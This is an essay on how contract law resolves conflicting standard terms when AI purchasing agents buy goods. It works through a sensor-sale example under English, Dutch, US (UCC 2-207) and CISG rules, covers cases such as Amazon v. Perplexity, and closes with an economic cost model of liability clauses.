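A buyer could still email its own terms before the purchase and argue that the seller had accepted them. That argument would be difficult at Level 1, because the buyer's agent then paid under the seller's posted terms. It would be close to hopeless at Level 3, because the agent had signed the seller's document.

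A buyer could presumably publish the file too. If a car manufacturer published it on the purchasing site its suppliers have to use, the suppliers' agents would accept the manufacturer's terms by going ahead. The advantage belongs to whichever side runs the system the other has to use, and for ordinary shoppers that is always the shop.

*MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) describes a way for individuals, rather than companies, to offer their own privacy terms, which a company's machines can then read and accept. The engineering body IEEE has approved the underlying method, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, declined a request in July 2026 for a meeting about the negotiation protocol.

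### Clickwrap and browsewrap when software visits the site

Courts decide whether going ahead with a deal counts as consent, even if a protocol declares that it does. They have spent about 25 years working out when people accept terms online.

A visitor accepts clickwrap terms by ticking a box or pressing a button marked "I agree". US courts usually enforce them if the page makes clear what the click means. Browsewrap terms sit behind a link, often at the bottom of the page, and are meant to bind anyone who uses the site. Courts enforce these much less readily. They generally ask whether the visitor knew about the terms or whether a reasonably careful person would have noticed them.

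In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software from a page that mentioned the licence only below the download button. The court refused to hold them to the licence's arbitration clause because a reasonable person might not have scrolled that far. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the link to the terms was easier to see, close to the buttons a shopper pressed to check out, but the court held that this wasn't enough to bind the shopper without something more to draw attention to the link.

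An older case about automated visitors, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), reached the opposite result. Verio used a software robot to query Register.com's database of website owners every day, and each answer came with conditions on the use of the data. Verio admitted that it knew about the conditions, and the court held Verio to them even though neither the company nor its robot had clicked "I agree".

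Level 1 of the Legal Context Protocol is a form of browsewrap because it requires no click, although Four Pillars compares it to clickwrap. The protocol's own *Appendix E* calls the extension of browsewrap to AI agents "unsettled" and notes that no binding authority establishes whether an agent's purchase at this level commits its user.

A user whose AI agent ticks a clickwrap box will have trouble escaping the terms. Under UETA the click is the user's own act, whether or not a person reviewed the terms. Retailers already work on that assumption. Target, for example, treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, PYMNTS reports. The user's strongest objection would be that the seller knew, or should have known, that the agent had no authority to accept.

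Browsewrap is harder to assess because courts look at details that affect what a person notices, such as the colour of a link and its distance from the "buy" button. An agent that reads the page's code may detect a grey footer link as easily as the price. Sellers can therefore argue that terms too obscure to bind a person are visible to software. Putting the terms in a file at a standard location strengthens that argument.

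A buyer who used a human agent usually couldn't avoid the terms by arguing that only the agent noticed them, since agency law generally treats what an agent learns in doing its job as known to the principal. A court that applied the same rule to software would probably bind the buyer whenever the logs showed that the agent had opened the terms. If the agent saw only a link and moved on, the case would be closer to *Nguyen*. A company that sends its agent to the same seller every week would, like Verio, be in a weaker position than a shopper whose agent visits once.

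It would be odd for a shopper to lose a protection merely by using software that reads faster than a person. Courts may hesitate to allow that, especially where the terms appear only in a file that no human visitor would see. Consumer law can also override a term the shopper has accepted. Appendix E gives the EU's rules on unfair terms as an example and says the protocol doesn't displace them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

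A merchant may want to use its terms to exclude agents completely. Amazon tried to exclude agents when it sued Perplexity in November 2025, but it relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, rather than on its terms.

The case concerned Comet, a Perplexity web browser that runs on the user's own computer, and its AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not permit this. It particularly objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. With that identification, Amazon could have blocked it.

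A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reversed that order on 4 August. To win under the hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The judges concluded that the user had accessed them, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

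Treating the agent as a tool fits UETA's approach to attribution, but the judges limited their holding to access under the hacking law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent.

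A footnote may matter more to merchants than the main ruling. It leaves Amazon free to use the terms its customers accept to control who enters its site. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks what that means for users. If the user is the one visiting Amazon, the user is also the one breaking its rules by sending an agent. He thinks websites need some way to refuse unwanted visitors, but people can't be expected to research whether they may visit each site.

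MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that the court was wrong about Perplexity's servers, the ruling on access could carry much less weight, because it depended on the record before the judges.

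Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. In its notice, Amazon relied on conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and respect a merchant's decision not to take part, as Amazon says food delivery apps do with restaurants.

At least in the states the Ninth Circuit covers, a merchant can currently keep agents out either by blocking them technically or by forbidding them in its terms and holding its customers to those terms. It probably can't rely on the hacking law against a provider whose agent runs in the user's own browser. This creates another possible problem for users, besides bad clauses, because a merchant that can ban agents by contract could admit only those that accept its standard terms without argument.

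### What the agent did and why it did it

Once a dispute starts, the buyer may have both kinds of log that Hoffman distinguishes, a record of what its agent did and an account of why. The record would cover the order the agent sent, the terms it downloaded, the limits it was working under and any human approval. The account would usually be the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, or an explanation it gives afterwards.

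A lawyer can answer most of the questions in this part of the case from a good record. A fingerprint can show which version of the terms the agent downloaded, and an AP2 mandate can show what the user had approved. Together, they show whether the agent exceeded its limits. But neither shows what an unclear clause means. The IETF's *ADRP* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an adopted standard, cites figures from Kleros, an online arbitration service, showing that about 40% of cases were about an ambiguous specification, not whether someone had acted. If the seller's terms promised replacement of "defective units" and the sensors failed only in cold weather, the parties could agree on every log entry and still disagree about whether the sensors were "defective".

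The record also can't show whether the buyer's agent weighed the arbitration clause and decided it was worth accepting, or never noticed it. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because contract law looks at outward conduct. The Legal Context Protocol relies on this principle, and its Appendix E describes the protocol's layered records as a substitute for "psychological inquiry".

The agent's reasons could matter in a few disputes. A buyer suing its agent provider would want to know whether the agent misread the instruction about arbitration or ignored it. A buyer pleading mistake might check the seller's logs for signs that the seller's agent noticed the error and did not disclose it. An agent's written reasoning could help either buyer find other evidence, but it could not prove much by itself.

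Hoffman proposes that companies deal with this in advance through a contract clause that excludes reasoning traces. Neither side then has to fight over thousands of lines of text that may not reflect how the decision came about. The clause disadvantages whichever side the traces would have helped, and nobody knows in advance which side that will be. If only the seller publishes terms, it can decide alone whether to include the clause.

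The reasons hardly matter in the actual sensor sale, because the two companies' logs show that each set of terms reached the other side before the goods shipped. Both sets are therefore relevant, and they contradict each other on liability.

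## Applying the rules for conflicting standard terms

Legal systems resolve that contradiction differently. On the same facts, the buyer would bear nearly all of the $100,000 loss under English law, the seller might bear all of it under Dutch law, and most American courts would divide it.

### The mirror-image and last-shot rules

Lawyers call the requirement that an acceptance match the offer exactly the mirror-image rule. A court that applies it to conflicting forms works through the messages in order:

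1. Find the first message definite enough to be an offer.
2. Treat every reply that changes a term as a rejection and a new offer.
3. Identify the offer that was still open when performance began.
4. Ask whether the other side accepted that offer, either in words or by performing.

The mirror-image rule usually leads to the last-shot rule. Steensgaard (2015), in *A Comparative View on 'Battle of the Forms' under the CISG*, calls the last-shot rule its logical extension, because after a series of counter-offers only the final one is still open to acceptance.

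In the sensor sale, the seller's confirmation contained the final set of standard terms. The buyer's agent did not object, and the buyer took the 400 sensors and paid, so the buyer accepted all of the seller's terms. The buyer can claim new sensors, but only in arbitration, and it bears the rest of the $100,000.

The English Court of Appeal decided a very similar case in *Tekdata v Amphenol* (2009). The buyer sent a purchase order on its terms, the seller acknowledged it on its own terms, and the buyer received the goods. The trial judge had preferred the buyer's terms because of the companies' long history together. The appeal judges found that history too weak to displace the usual analysis and applied the seller's terms, as Coulson (2021) recounts in *TRW v Panasonic*.

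Something as small as a stamp on a delivery note can count as sending the last terms. In a 1968 case about whisky, a driver brought a warehouse a delivery note that referred to his company's conditions. The warehouse stamped the note "received under" its own conditions, and the driver handed over the whisky, so the warehouse's terms governed.

The leading English case is *Butler Machine Tool v Ex-Cell-O* (1977). In May 1969 Butler offered to sell a machine tool for £75,535. Its standard terms let it charge more if its costs rose before delivery, and provided that they would prevail over any terms in the buyer's order. Ex-Cell-O ordered the machine on its own terms, which had no such price clause. The order had a tear-off slip at the foot for Butler to sign, accepting the order on Ex-Cell-O's terms. Butler signed the slip and returned it with a letter saying that the order was "in accordance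 with" its earlier quotation. By the time Ex-Cell-O took delivery in November 1970, Butler was claiming another £2,892.

The trial judge awarded Butler the money, largely because Butler had claimed priority so emphatically in its form. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Ex-Cell-O's order was a counter-offer that ended Butler's offer, and that Butler accepted the counter-offer by signing the slip. The judges thought Butler had mentioned the quotation in its letter only to identify the machine and its price, so the letter did not restore Butler's standard terms.

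Steensgaard lists *Butler* among the last-shot cases, whereas Coulson says the last shot did not decide it. They differ mostly in what they call the last shot. Butler's letter was the last document, but the terms that prevailed were those of Ex-Cell-O's order, which was the last real offer.

Lord Denning, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but thought the traditional analysis was often out of date. He preferred to read all the documents together and replace any irreconcilable terms with something reasonable. This approach would have brought English law close to the knock-out rule, under which conflicting terms cancel each other and default rules fill the gap. His colleague Lord Justice Lawton insisted on "set rules", and English courts have mostly followed Lawton. They make an exception if the documents and the parties' conduct show a common intention that other terms should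 prevail.

### Winning before the first order

A company can avoid a contest over whose terms govern by getting the other side to agree to its terms in advance. TRW, a supplier of parking brakes to the car industry, bought resistors from Panasonic. In January 2011 a TRW employee signed a "customer file", a form Panasonic required from its customers, with Panasonic's general conditions on the back. Under those conditions, a buyer's conflicting terms would have no effect even if Panasonic delivered the goods without objecting to them.

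TRW ordered resistors from Panasonic in 2015 and 2016 on its own terms. Both orders stated that starting to deliver would count as accepting those terms, and Panasonic delivered. TRW later sued in London, alleging that the resistors were defective, and Panasonic replied that its own conditions required TRW to sue in Hamburg.

The Court of Appeal ruled for Panasonic in 2021. Coulson held that TRW had agreed to Panasonic's conditions in 2011 and could not later withdraw that consent. The judges decided only where TRW had to bring its claim, but their reasoning would apply equally to a liability clause.

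Butler had also included a clause in its form stating that its terms prevailed over the buyer's, but the clause was ineffective. Panasonic drafted its conditions more carefully, but it also had TRW's signature, which Coulson called "the only overt sign of an agreement".

Suppose someone at the sensor buyer had accepted the seller's terms when opening an account three years earlier, and those terms included a clause like Panasonic's. The buyer's own terms would then have no effect, even if its agent attached them to every order. The buyer would bear the $100,000, less the value of some new sensors, and it could not blame its AI agent because a person had agreed to the seller's terms. A large buyer could use the same method against its suppliers.

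Dutch law gives priority to the first form even without a signature. Under the first-shot rule in article 6:225(3) of the Dutch Civil Code, a second reference to standard terms has no effect unless it explicitly rejects the first set. This rule would make the sensor seller liable for the full $100,000 unless its confirmation had explicitly rejected the buyer's terms. Steensgaard notes that few legal systems have such a rule, since overriding the mirror-image rule requires a specific statute.

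### Section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code

Section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code departs from the mirror-image rule for sales of goods in the United States. New York's version, *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (New York State Senate, 2014), has three subsections, and a court may need to apply all of them.

Under subsection 1, a definite and timely acceptance forms a contract even if it adds to or changes the terms of the offer. The seller's agent confirmed 400 sensors at $50, so the companies had a contract before anything shipped, and the buyer could no longer switch to a supplier that had dropped its price to $40. The drafters wanted to stop companies from backing out of deals to get a better price. Ostas and Darr (1996), in *Redrafting U.C.C. Section 2-207*, cite a New York case from 1915 in which a buyer used the mirror-image rule to escape a purchase after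 the market price fell.

Under an exception in subsection 1, a reply isn't an acceptance if the sender makes it "expressly" conditional on the other side's assent to the new terms. Courts read this exception narrowly. Posner (1994), in *Northrop Corporation v. Litronic Industries*, explained that judges doubt whether even businesspeople read boilerplate, and so are reluctant to let a printed condition prevent a contract. Ostas and Darr complain that nobody can be sure how conspicuous the condition has to be.

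If the seller's confirmation contained no such condition, the court goes on to subsection 2, which deals with "additional" terms. These are proposals to add something to the contract. Between merchants they become part of it automatically, unless:

- the offer expressly limited acceptance to its own terms;
- the new terms would materially alter the contract; or
- the party that made the offer objects within a reasonable time.

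The seller's arbitration clause is an additional term, because the buyer's form had no clause on arbitration. The buyer's agent did not object, so the clause is excluded only if it materially alters the contract. Courts have disagreed about whether arbitration clauses do. New York's highest court treated one as material in *Marlene Industries v. Carnac Textiles* (1978). In *Schulze & Burch v. Tree Top* (1987), a federal appeals court held that one was part of the contract because the same clause had appeared in nine earlier confirmations, so it could hardly have surprised the buyer. An AI agent that reorders sensors every week would build up such a history quickly.

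The code's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the section, give examples of material terms, including a clause that removes the standard warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Clauses charging interest on overdue invoices or "limiting remedy in a reasonable manner" are not material. The remedy example could hurt a buyer whose form did not mention liability. The seller could argue that replacing faulty goods is a reasonable remedy, so its clause became part of the contract without anyone at the buyer noticing. The sensor buyer is better placed because its form addressed liability and its clause conflicts with the seller's.

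#### How courts treat "different" terms

The seller's liability clause changes something in the offer, so it is a "different" term. Subsection 1 mentions different terms, but subsection 2 in New York and most other states mentions only additional ones. Posner thought this was a drafting error. Courts have filled the gap in three ways:

- Most cancel both clauses and apply the code's default rules.
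- A minority ignore the changed clause in the acceptance and keep the one in the offer.
- California treats a different term as if it were additional, so a material change fails and the offer's clause stands.

Under the majority approach, the sensor seller owes the buyer the part of the $100,000 loss that the seller had reason to foresee and the buyer could not reasonably have prevented. Under either of the other approaches, the seller owes the full $100,000, because reducing liability from all loss to replacement is plainly a material change.

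*Northrop* is an example of the majority approach. Litronic offered to sell Northrop four circuit boards at $19,000 each with a 90-day warranty. Northrop accepted by telephone and said that a purchase order would follow. Its standard purchase order, which Litronic had seen before, contained a warranty with no time limit. Five or six months after delivery, Northrop returned three boards as defective, and Litronic refused to take them back because its 90-day warranty had expired.

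Posner preferred California's solution, under which Litronic would have won. But he had to predict what Illinois courts would do, and he expected them to follow the majority. Both warranties therefore dropped out, and Northrop had only the "reasonable time" that the code allows for rejecting faulty goods. Northrop still won, because the trial court had found six months reasonable given how long the boards took to test.

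The reasoning behind the majority rule is that each company wanted a deal and neither agreed to the other's clause. Posner admitted that the company replying to an offer may have sent its form without thinking, but said the company making the offer was just as likely to have done so. That makes it hard to justify favouring either form.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-207* changes subsection 2 to refer to "additional or different terms", which seems to require California's approach. Yet a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law in *Ionics v. Elmwood Sensors* (1997) knocked out both sides' terms. Ionics had bought thermostats for its water dispensers, some of which caught fire. Ionics' form preserved all its legal remedies, whereas Elmwood's limited them and made acceptance conditional on Ionics' assent. Because of that condition, the court decided the case under subsection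 3.

#### Contract by conduct

Subsection 3 applies when the forms do not create a contract but both companies behave as if they had one. The contract then consists of the terms on which the forms agree, plus the code's default rules. If the sensor seller had made its confirmation expressly conditional on the buyer's assent, the forms would not have created a contract. The companies would have created one by shipping and paying, but it would not have included either liability clause or the arbitration clause.

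Ostas and Darr point out that a seller could try to avoid this result by arguing that a conditional confirmation is a counter-offer, which the buyer accepts by taking the goods, so subsection 3 never applies. This argument would in effect restore the last-shot rule. The court in *Ionics* rejected it and overruled one of its earlier decisions.

So a seller that insists on its own terms and then ships anyway usually ends up with the default rules. An "expressly conditional" clause protects the seller only if it holds the goods until the buyer agrees to those terms.

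### International sales

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) normally applies to sales between companies in different countries if both countries have joined it and the companies have not excluded it. Suppose the sensor buyer is in Ohio and the seller is in Munich.

Article 19 follows the mirror-image rule, except that immaterial changes become part of the contract unless the other side objects without undue delay. Changes to the extent of a party's liability or to the settlement of disputes are material. Both of the seller's clauses are therefore material, so its confirmation is a counter-offer.

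The convention has no specific rule for cases where the companies perform anyway. Delegates at the drafting conference narrowly rejected a proposal to add a knock-out rule. Steensgaard found that US courts have since applied the last-shot rule almost without exception, while German courts have mostly used the knock-out rule since 2002. In 2013 a federal court in Pennsylvania relied on German cases to justify a last-shot result, although the German courts had applied the knock-out rule in those cases.

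The German position comes from a Supreme Court case about defective milk powder. Unusually, the seller wanted to rely on a damages cap in the buyer's form. But the seller's own form had rejected all other terms. The court knocked out the cap because it conflicted with this rejection. It would not let the seller pick the clauses it liked from a form it had refused.

The buyer in Ohio could therefore recover its foreseeable loss in a German court but get only new sensors in an American one. It would also do worse in an American court than if it had bought from a seller in Texas, because section 2-207 would have applied to that sale.

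Scholars disagree about which reading of the convention is right. The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of experts, supports the knock-out rule in its opinion *Inclusion of Standard Terms under the CISG* (2013), arguing that the rule fits what typical companies intend and that last-shot results are often random and unfair. Steensgaard replies that article 19 adopts the mirror-image rule, and that courts need some other legal basis to depart from it. He seems to have the better argument on the text. But he concedes that a company that ships or pays may believe it already has a contract, and in that case performance is poor evidence that it accepted the other side's standard terms.

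The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts are non-binding rules that companies can choose for their contracts and that arbitrators sometimes apply. Article 2.1.22 expressly covers conflicting standard terms. If companies agree on everything except their standard terms, they have a contract on the agreed points, plus any standard terms that are "common in substance". A company can prevent this by clearly indicating, in advance or promptly afterwards, that it does not intend to be bound by such a contract.

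Whether the sensor seller's arbitration clause enters the contract may depend on how the knock-out rule is worded. Article 2.1.22 excludes the clause because only the seller's form contains it. The German court said that standard terms enter the contract insofar as they don't contradict each other. The buyer's form doesn't mention arbitration, so under that wording the clause might enter the contract. If the buyer's form had rejected all other terms, as the milk powder seller's did, the clause would probably have been excluded.

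The knock-out rule can also leave a company with a contract it would never have made. Steensgaard gives the example of a seller that offers a low price in return for limited liability. If the sensor seller set its price at $50 on that basis, it still has to honour the price after losing that limit. Neither company can be sure what the contract contains until a court has ruled.

| Rule | Whose liability clause governs | Who bears the $100,000 | Court or arbitration |
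|---|---|---|---|
| Last-shot rule (England; US courts under the CISG) | Seller's | Buyer, apart from new sensors | Arbitration |
| Seller's terms signed in advance, as in *TRW* | Seller's | Buyer, apart from new sensors | Arbitration |
| First-shot rule (Netherlands) | Buyer's, unless the seller expressly rejected it | Seller | Court |
| Section 2-207, majority view | Neither | Seller for foreseeable, unavoidable loss; buyer for the rest | Court, if the arbitration clause is material |
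| Section 2-207, minority and California views | Buyer's | Seller | Court, if the arbitration clause is material |
| Section 2-207(3), contract by conduct | Neither | Seller for foreseeable, unavoidable loss; buyer for the rest | Court |
| Knock-out rule (German courts under the CISG) | Neither | Seller for foreseeable loss; buyer for the rest | Uncertain |
| UNIDROIT article 2.1.22 | Neither | Seller for foreseeable loss; buyer for the rest | Court |

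### When both companies post their terms online

All these rules assume that each side sent the other its own form, but an agent that buys under a seller's posted terms sends none. Mark Lemley proposed a solution to part of this problem in *Terms of Use*, a 2006 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*.

Lemley observed that courts had enforced browsewrap terms almost entirely against businesses rather than consumers. Because employees' acts bind their company, a large firm may "agree" to dozens or even hundreds of sets of website terms a day as its staff use the internet. Nobody reads these terms, and many will conflict with one another and with the firm's own website terms. Lemley compared this with the mid-twentieth century, when companies began printing terms on the backs of orders and invoices. He proposed a solution similar to the code's. If two businesses' terms conflict and neither business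 was willing to give up the deal over them, neither set should govern the disputed point.

The comparison is stronger now because AI agents can visit far more websites than employees do. If the sensor seller's agent had checked delivery details on the buyer's supplier website, and that site's terms made suppliers liable for all loss, Lemley's approach would treat the two companies' terms as conflicting forms. The liability clauses would cancel out, and the buyer could recover its foreseeable loss.

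But the seller can reasonably respond that its terms covered this purchase and the buyer's agent bought under them, while the seller's own agent merely looked something up. A court that accepted this argument would not treat the two sets of terms as equal. Lemley's proposal also doesn't help a shopper, who has no website terms.

### Does an agent that reads the terms agree to them?

The law on conflicting forms developed for companies that filed each other's standard terms without reading them. Steensgaard criticises the last-shot rule on this ground, arguing that a buyer that hasn't read the seller's changes doesn't recognise them as a counter-offer, so it can hardly mean to accept them when it pays.

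That criticism is weaker if the buyer's agent reads every word. The agent received the liability clause, processed it and let the purchase go ahead. But it may have processed the clause without weighing it, and the warehouse staff who accepted the sensors did not know what the agent had read.

Under the last-shot rule, whether the agent read the clause probably does not matter, because courts look at outward conduct. The CISG Advisory Council takes the same view of a company that reads none of the terms.

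Whether an agent read a clause could matter more under section 2-207. According to the official comments, material terms stay out because they would cause surprise or hardship if included "without express awareness". The seller could point to a log showing that the buyer's agent had opened the clause and argue that the buyer was aware of it. But under the same comments, a material term enters only if the other party "expressly" agrees, and where two confirming forms conflict, each side is even assumed to object to the other's clause. On that basis, an agent that reads the clause and stays silent has not agreed to it.

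An agent that replies puts its user at greater risk. Language models tend to answer messages and to be agreeable. Suppose the buyer's agent had responded to the confirmation with "Thank you, we accept your confirmation and its terms." Its user would then be in roughly the position Butler was in after signing the slip, having accepted the other side's terms in writing. Even under section 2-207, a court could find that the buyer had expressly agreed to those terms. The buyer would then lose the protection of the knock-out rule, which could cost it most of the $100,000.

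FBT Gibbons suggests that users may also be able to argue that the terms are unfair. Courts seldom strike down standard online terms on this ground, partly because the user had a chance to read them before clicking. That reason is weaker when an agent went through the checkout and its user never saw the page. The firm still expects courts to be reluctant, since the terms are no more one-sided than before. The argument would probably help a shopper more than a company that chose to automate its purchasing.

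### When both agents insist on their own terms

Businesspeople often avoid arguing about standard terms. Steensgaard cites studies of manufacturers in Wisconsin and Bristol, who worried that legal demands would make them look difficult and put the deal at risk. An AI agent would not hold back for these reasons unless its designers built it to. Two agents could each reject the other's terms in every message with almost no effort.

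If neither side gives way and nothing ships, there is probably no contract under any of these rules. That may be good for the buyer, which can look for another supplier, but bad if its factory needs 400 sensors by Friday.

If the seller ships regardless, the result is usually the same as under the knock-out rule. Section 2-207(3) produces that result directly, and English law can produce it too. In *GHSP v AB Electronic* (2010), a High Court case about defective sensors for car pedals, the buyer's terms imposed unlimited liability on the seller, while the seller's terms restricted it. Each company had repeatedly refused the other's terms, so the judge could not treat performance as acceptance of either set. He applied the default rules for sales of goods, which placed no cap on the seller's liability.

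Under English law, the sensor buyer was therefore entitled only to new sensors because its agent stayed silent. If the agent had clearly and repeatedly rejected the seller's terms, the buyer might have been entitled to compensation for its foreseeable loss.

An automatic refusal may not be enough to avoid the knock-out rule. The CISG Advisory Council thinks that a party has to object explicitly, and that a clause in its standard terms rejecting all other terms should not be sufficient. An AI agent can write a new message for each deal, addressed to the seller and naming the clause it rejects. This looks like an individual objection, but if the agent sends one in every transaction and always goes ahead with the deal anyway, a court may reasonably give it no more weight than a printed form.

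### When replies take seconds

Steensgaard also objects that, under the last-shot rule, chance can decide who sends the final terms, and companies may keep resending their forms so that theirs is last. Exchanging paper forms was slow and a nuisance, but AI agents can exchange forms hundreds of times before anyone handles the goods.

Suppose the buyer's agent automatically answers every confirmation with a receipt that restates the buyer's terms. The seller's confirmation arrives at 10:00:00 and the receipt goes out two seconds later. When the seller ships that afternoon, the buyer's terms are the last ones offered, so the seller accepts them by shipping and owes the full $100,000. But if the seller's agent attaches the seller's terms to a dispatch notice at 10:00:05, the loss moves back to the buyer, even though neither company has decided anything about liability in those five seconds.

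Programmers would soon learn to exploit this. A seller's system could hold back its final message until a lorry was ready to leave, so that the buyer's agent had no time to answer. But a message that arrives after the contract is made normally cannot change it, so the companies would argue about exactly when performance began.

An English court would not have to accept that result. It could find that two companies whose systems kept restating their own terms never had a common intention to use either set, much as the judge did in *GHSP*. That would be sensible, but it would reduce the certainty that judges have cited as a reason for keeping the last-shot rule. The first-shot rule has a similar weakness when two agents send their terms at almost the same time. The majority view of section 2-207 and the UNIDROIT rule largely avoid the problem, because two conflicting liability clauses cancel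 each other out regardless of which came first.

No court appears to have decided a case between AI agents with conflicting standard terms. *Quoine* involved automated trades, but the dispute was over a mistaken price on one exchange, not competing forms. FBT Gibbons expects judges to apply familiar contract law rather than invent special rules for AI. It foresees ordinary cases, such as a purchasing agent placing a routine order after the supplier has changed its liability clause and no human has reviewed the change. Even when such disputes arise, there may be few published decisions, because companies settle many claims and, if the seller's arbitration clause holds, the arbitrator will usually decide in private.

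## Comparing the rules by the terms they lead parties to write

The rules for conflicting forms decide who pays after the sensors fail, and they can also affect whether the sensors fail. A company that knows which terms a court will enforce can draft its form accordingly, and those terms affect how much care each side takes. Economists therefore ask which rule leads the parties to write the terms with the lowest joint cost to the buyer and seller.

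This comparison largely ignores which company bears the cost, because the price can compensate for it. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) sets out the usual reasoning that rational parties choose the terms that create the largest total gain, then divide that gain through the price. For example, a seller that accepts more liability charges more.

### Joint cost in the sensor sale

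Suppose orders like this one fail 2% of the time and a failure costs the buyer $100,000. The seller can test the batch for $200, which cuts the chance of failure to 0.4%. The buyer can keep spare stock for $50, which cuts its loss from a failure to $40,000. Leaving aside the cost of replacing the sensors, the companies' expected joint cost is what they spend on these precautions plus the chance of failure times the buyer's loss.

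| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% of $100,000 = $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Spare stock only | $50 | 2% of $40,000 = $800 | $850 |
| Testing only | $200 | 0.4% of $100,000 = $400 | $600 |
| Testing and spare stock | $250 | 0.4% of $40,000 = $160 | $410 |

It is cheapest to take both precautions, but each company takes its own only if the liability clause makes that worthwhile.

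Under the seller's exclusion, the seller pays nothing for a failure, so it has no reason to spend $200 on testing. The buyer bears the whole loss and keeps spare stock. The joint cost is $850.

If the seller is liable for everything, it tests the batch, because testing reduces its expected cost from $2,000 to $600. But the buyer gets full compensation whatever happens, so it doesn't spend its $50, and the joint cost is $600.

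Now suppose the contract makes the seller liable for losses up to $35,000. The seller expects to spend $700 without testing (2% of $35,000) and $340 with testing, so it tests. The buyer bears any loss above the cap. Without spare stock, that loss is $65,000, or $260 on average at the lower failure rate. With spare stock, it is $5,000, or $20 on average, plus $50 for the stock. The buyer therefore keeps the stock, and the joint cost falls to $410.

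Any cap between $12,500 and $87,500 leads to the same precautions as a $35,000 cap. With a lower cap, testing saves the seller less than the $200 it costs, and with a higher one, spare stock saves the buyer less than the $50 it costs.

Replacing the exclusion with the $35,000 cap raises the seller's expected cost by $340 and lowers the buyer's from $850 to $70. Both companies therefore gain if the price rises by between $0.85 and $1.95 a sensor.

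The $850 figure for the exclusion assumes the buyer knows about it, but in the sensor sale nobody did. The buyer's managers could have believed their own form made the seller liable and therefore kept no spare stock, while the seller relied on its exclusion and did no testing. The joint cost would then be $2,000, the highest of the four, because each company would have thought the other carried the risk.

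### Why neither company writes the cap

A seller that puts the cap in its form takes on an expected cost of $340, and a buyer that doesn't read the form won't pay a higher price in return. Likewise, a buyer that replaced full liability with the cap would lose $70 on average and save the seller $260, but a seller that hasn't read the concession won't lower its price.

Default rules don't produce the cap either. The Uniform Commercial Code's liability rule has to cover both 400 sensors and a shipload of steel, so it can't set a figure that suits each sale. If the seller had reason to foresee the $100,000 loss, the rule comes close to full liability, with a joint cost of $600. In principle, a court could do better by refusing compensation for the $60,000 that spare stock would have saved, since the code excludes losses the buyer could reasonably have prevented. But courts usually apply that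 limit to what a buyer does after discovering the fault, not to stock it could have bought beforehand. Craswell mentions this weakness in *The sound of one form battling*, where he says full liability may leave buyers with too little reason to reduce their own losses.

Avery Katz's *The Strategic Structure of Offer and Acceptance* (1990) analyses contract formation as a game, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The law sets the rules of the game, such as who may reply to an offer and whether silence or performance counts as acceptance. Changing one of those rules can therefore change how the parties behave long before any dispute.

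Under the last-shot rule, the sensor sale can be treated as a game in which the seller sends the final form. If the seller expects the buyer not to read it, the exclusion is the seller's best clause. If the buyer expects an exclusion, it gains little by paying someone to check for one, so it keeps spare stock and leaves the form unread. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The companies stay at $850 even though both would prefer the cap at a slightly higher price.

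This kind of analysis assumes that somebody chose the clauses with the other side's response in mind. Credit Slips' *The Form Knows Best (Does it Really?)* (2025) gives reason to doubt that. It presents a study based on more than 170 interviews with senior lawyers who work on company takeovers, government bonds and large corporate loans. The lawyers said they rarely consult case law, and described clauses that survive because earlier contracts contained them. If lawyers on billion-dollar deals copy clauses without much thought, a change in the rule for conflicting forms may take years to change the wording of an order form for sensors.

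Still, the incentives matter over time, and both main rules create poor ones. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *An Ex-Ante View of the Battle of the Forms*, draws this conclusion from experience with the international sales convention. Under the last-shot rule, a harsh form that arrives last governs just as fully as a mild one would. Under the knock-out rule, a seller that offers a $35,000 cap when the buyer demands full liability loses its clause, just as it would have lost a total exclusion of liability.

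### The case for the mirror-image rule

Douglas Baird and Robert Weisberg argued in 1982 for a return to a modified mirror-image rule. A common complaint was that the old rule let companies escape deals when the market price moved, but they replied that courts had seldom applied it so rigidly. They also pointed out that the buyer is sometimes better placed than the seller to guard against faulty goods. In that case the seller's exclusion of the code's warranty may be better than the warranty, and a rule that strikes out the exclusion makes the contract worse.

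Changing one number in the sensor sale shows how this can happen. If testing cost $2,000 instead of $200, a fully liable seller wouldn't test, because testing would save it only $1,600. The buyer would be fully compensated, so it would keep no spare stock, and the joint cost would be $2,000. Under the seller's exclusion, the joint cost would still be only $850. A court that replaced the exclusion with full liability would therefore make the companies $1,150 worse off between them.

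Under the mirror-image rule, the last form to arrive prevails whether or not its terms are good. With testing back at $200, the seller's exclusion costs $250 more than full liability, but it still prevails if it comes last. Competition could push sellers towards better terms, but mainly if buyers compare those terms before they order.

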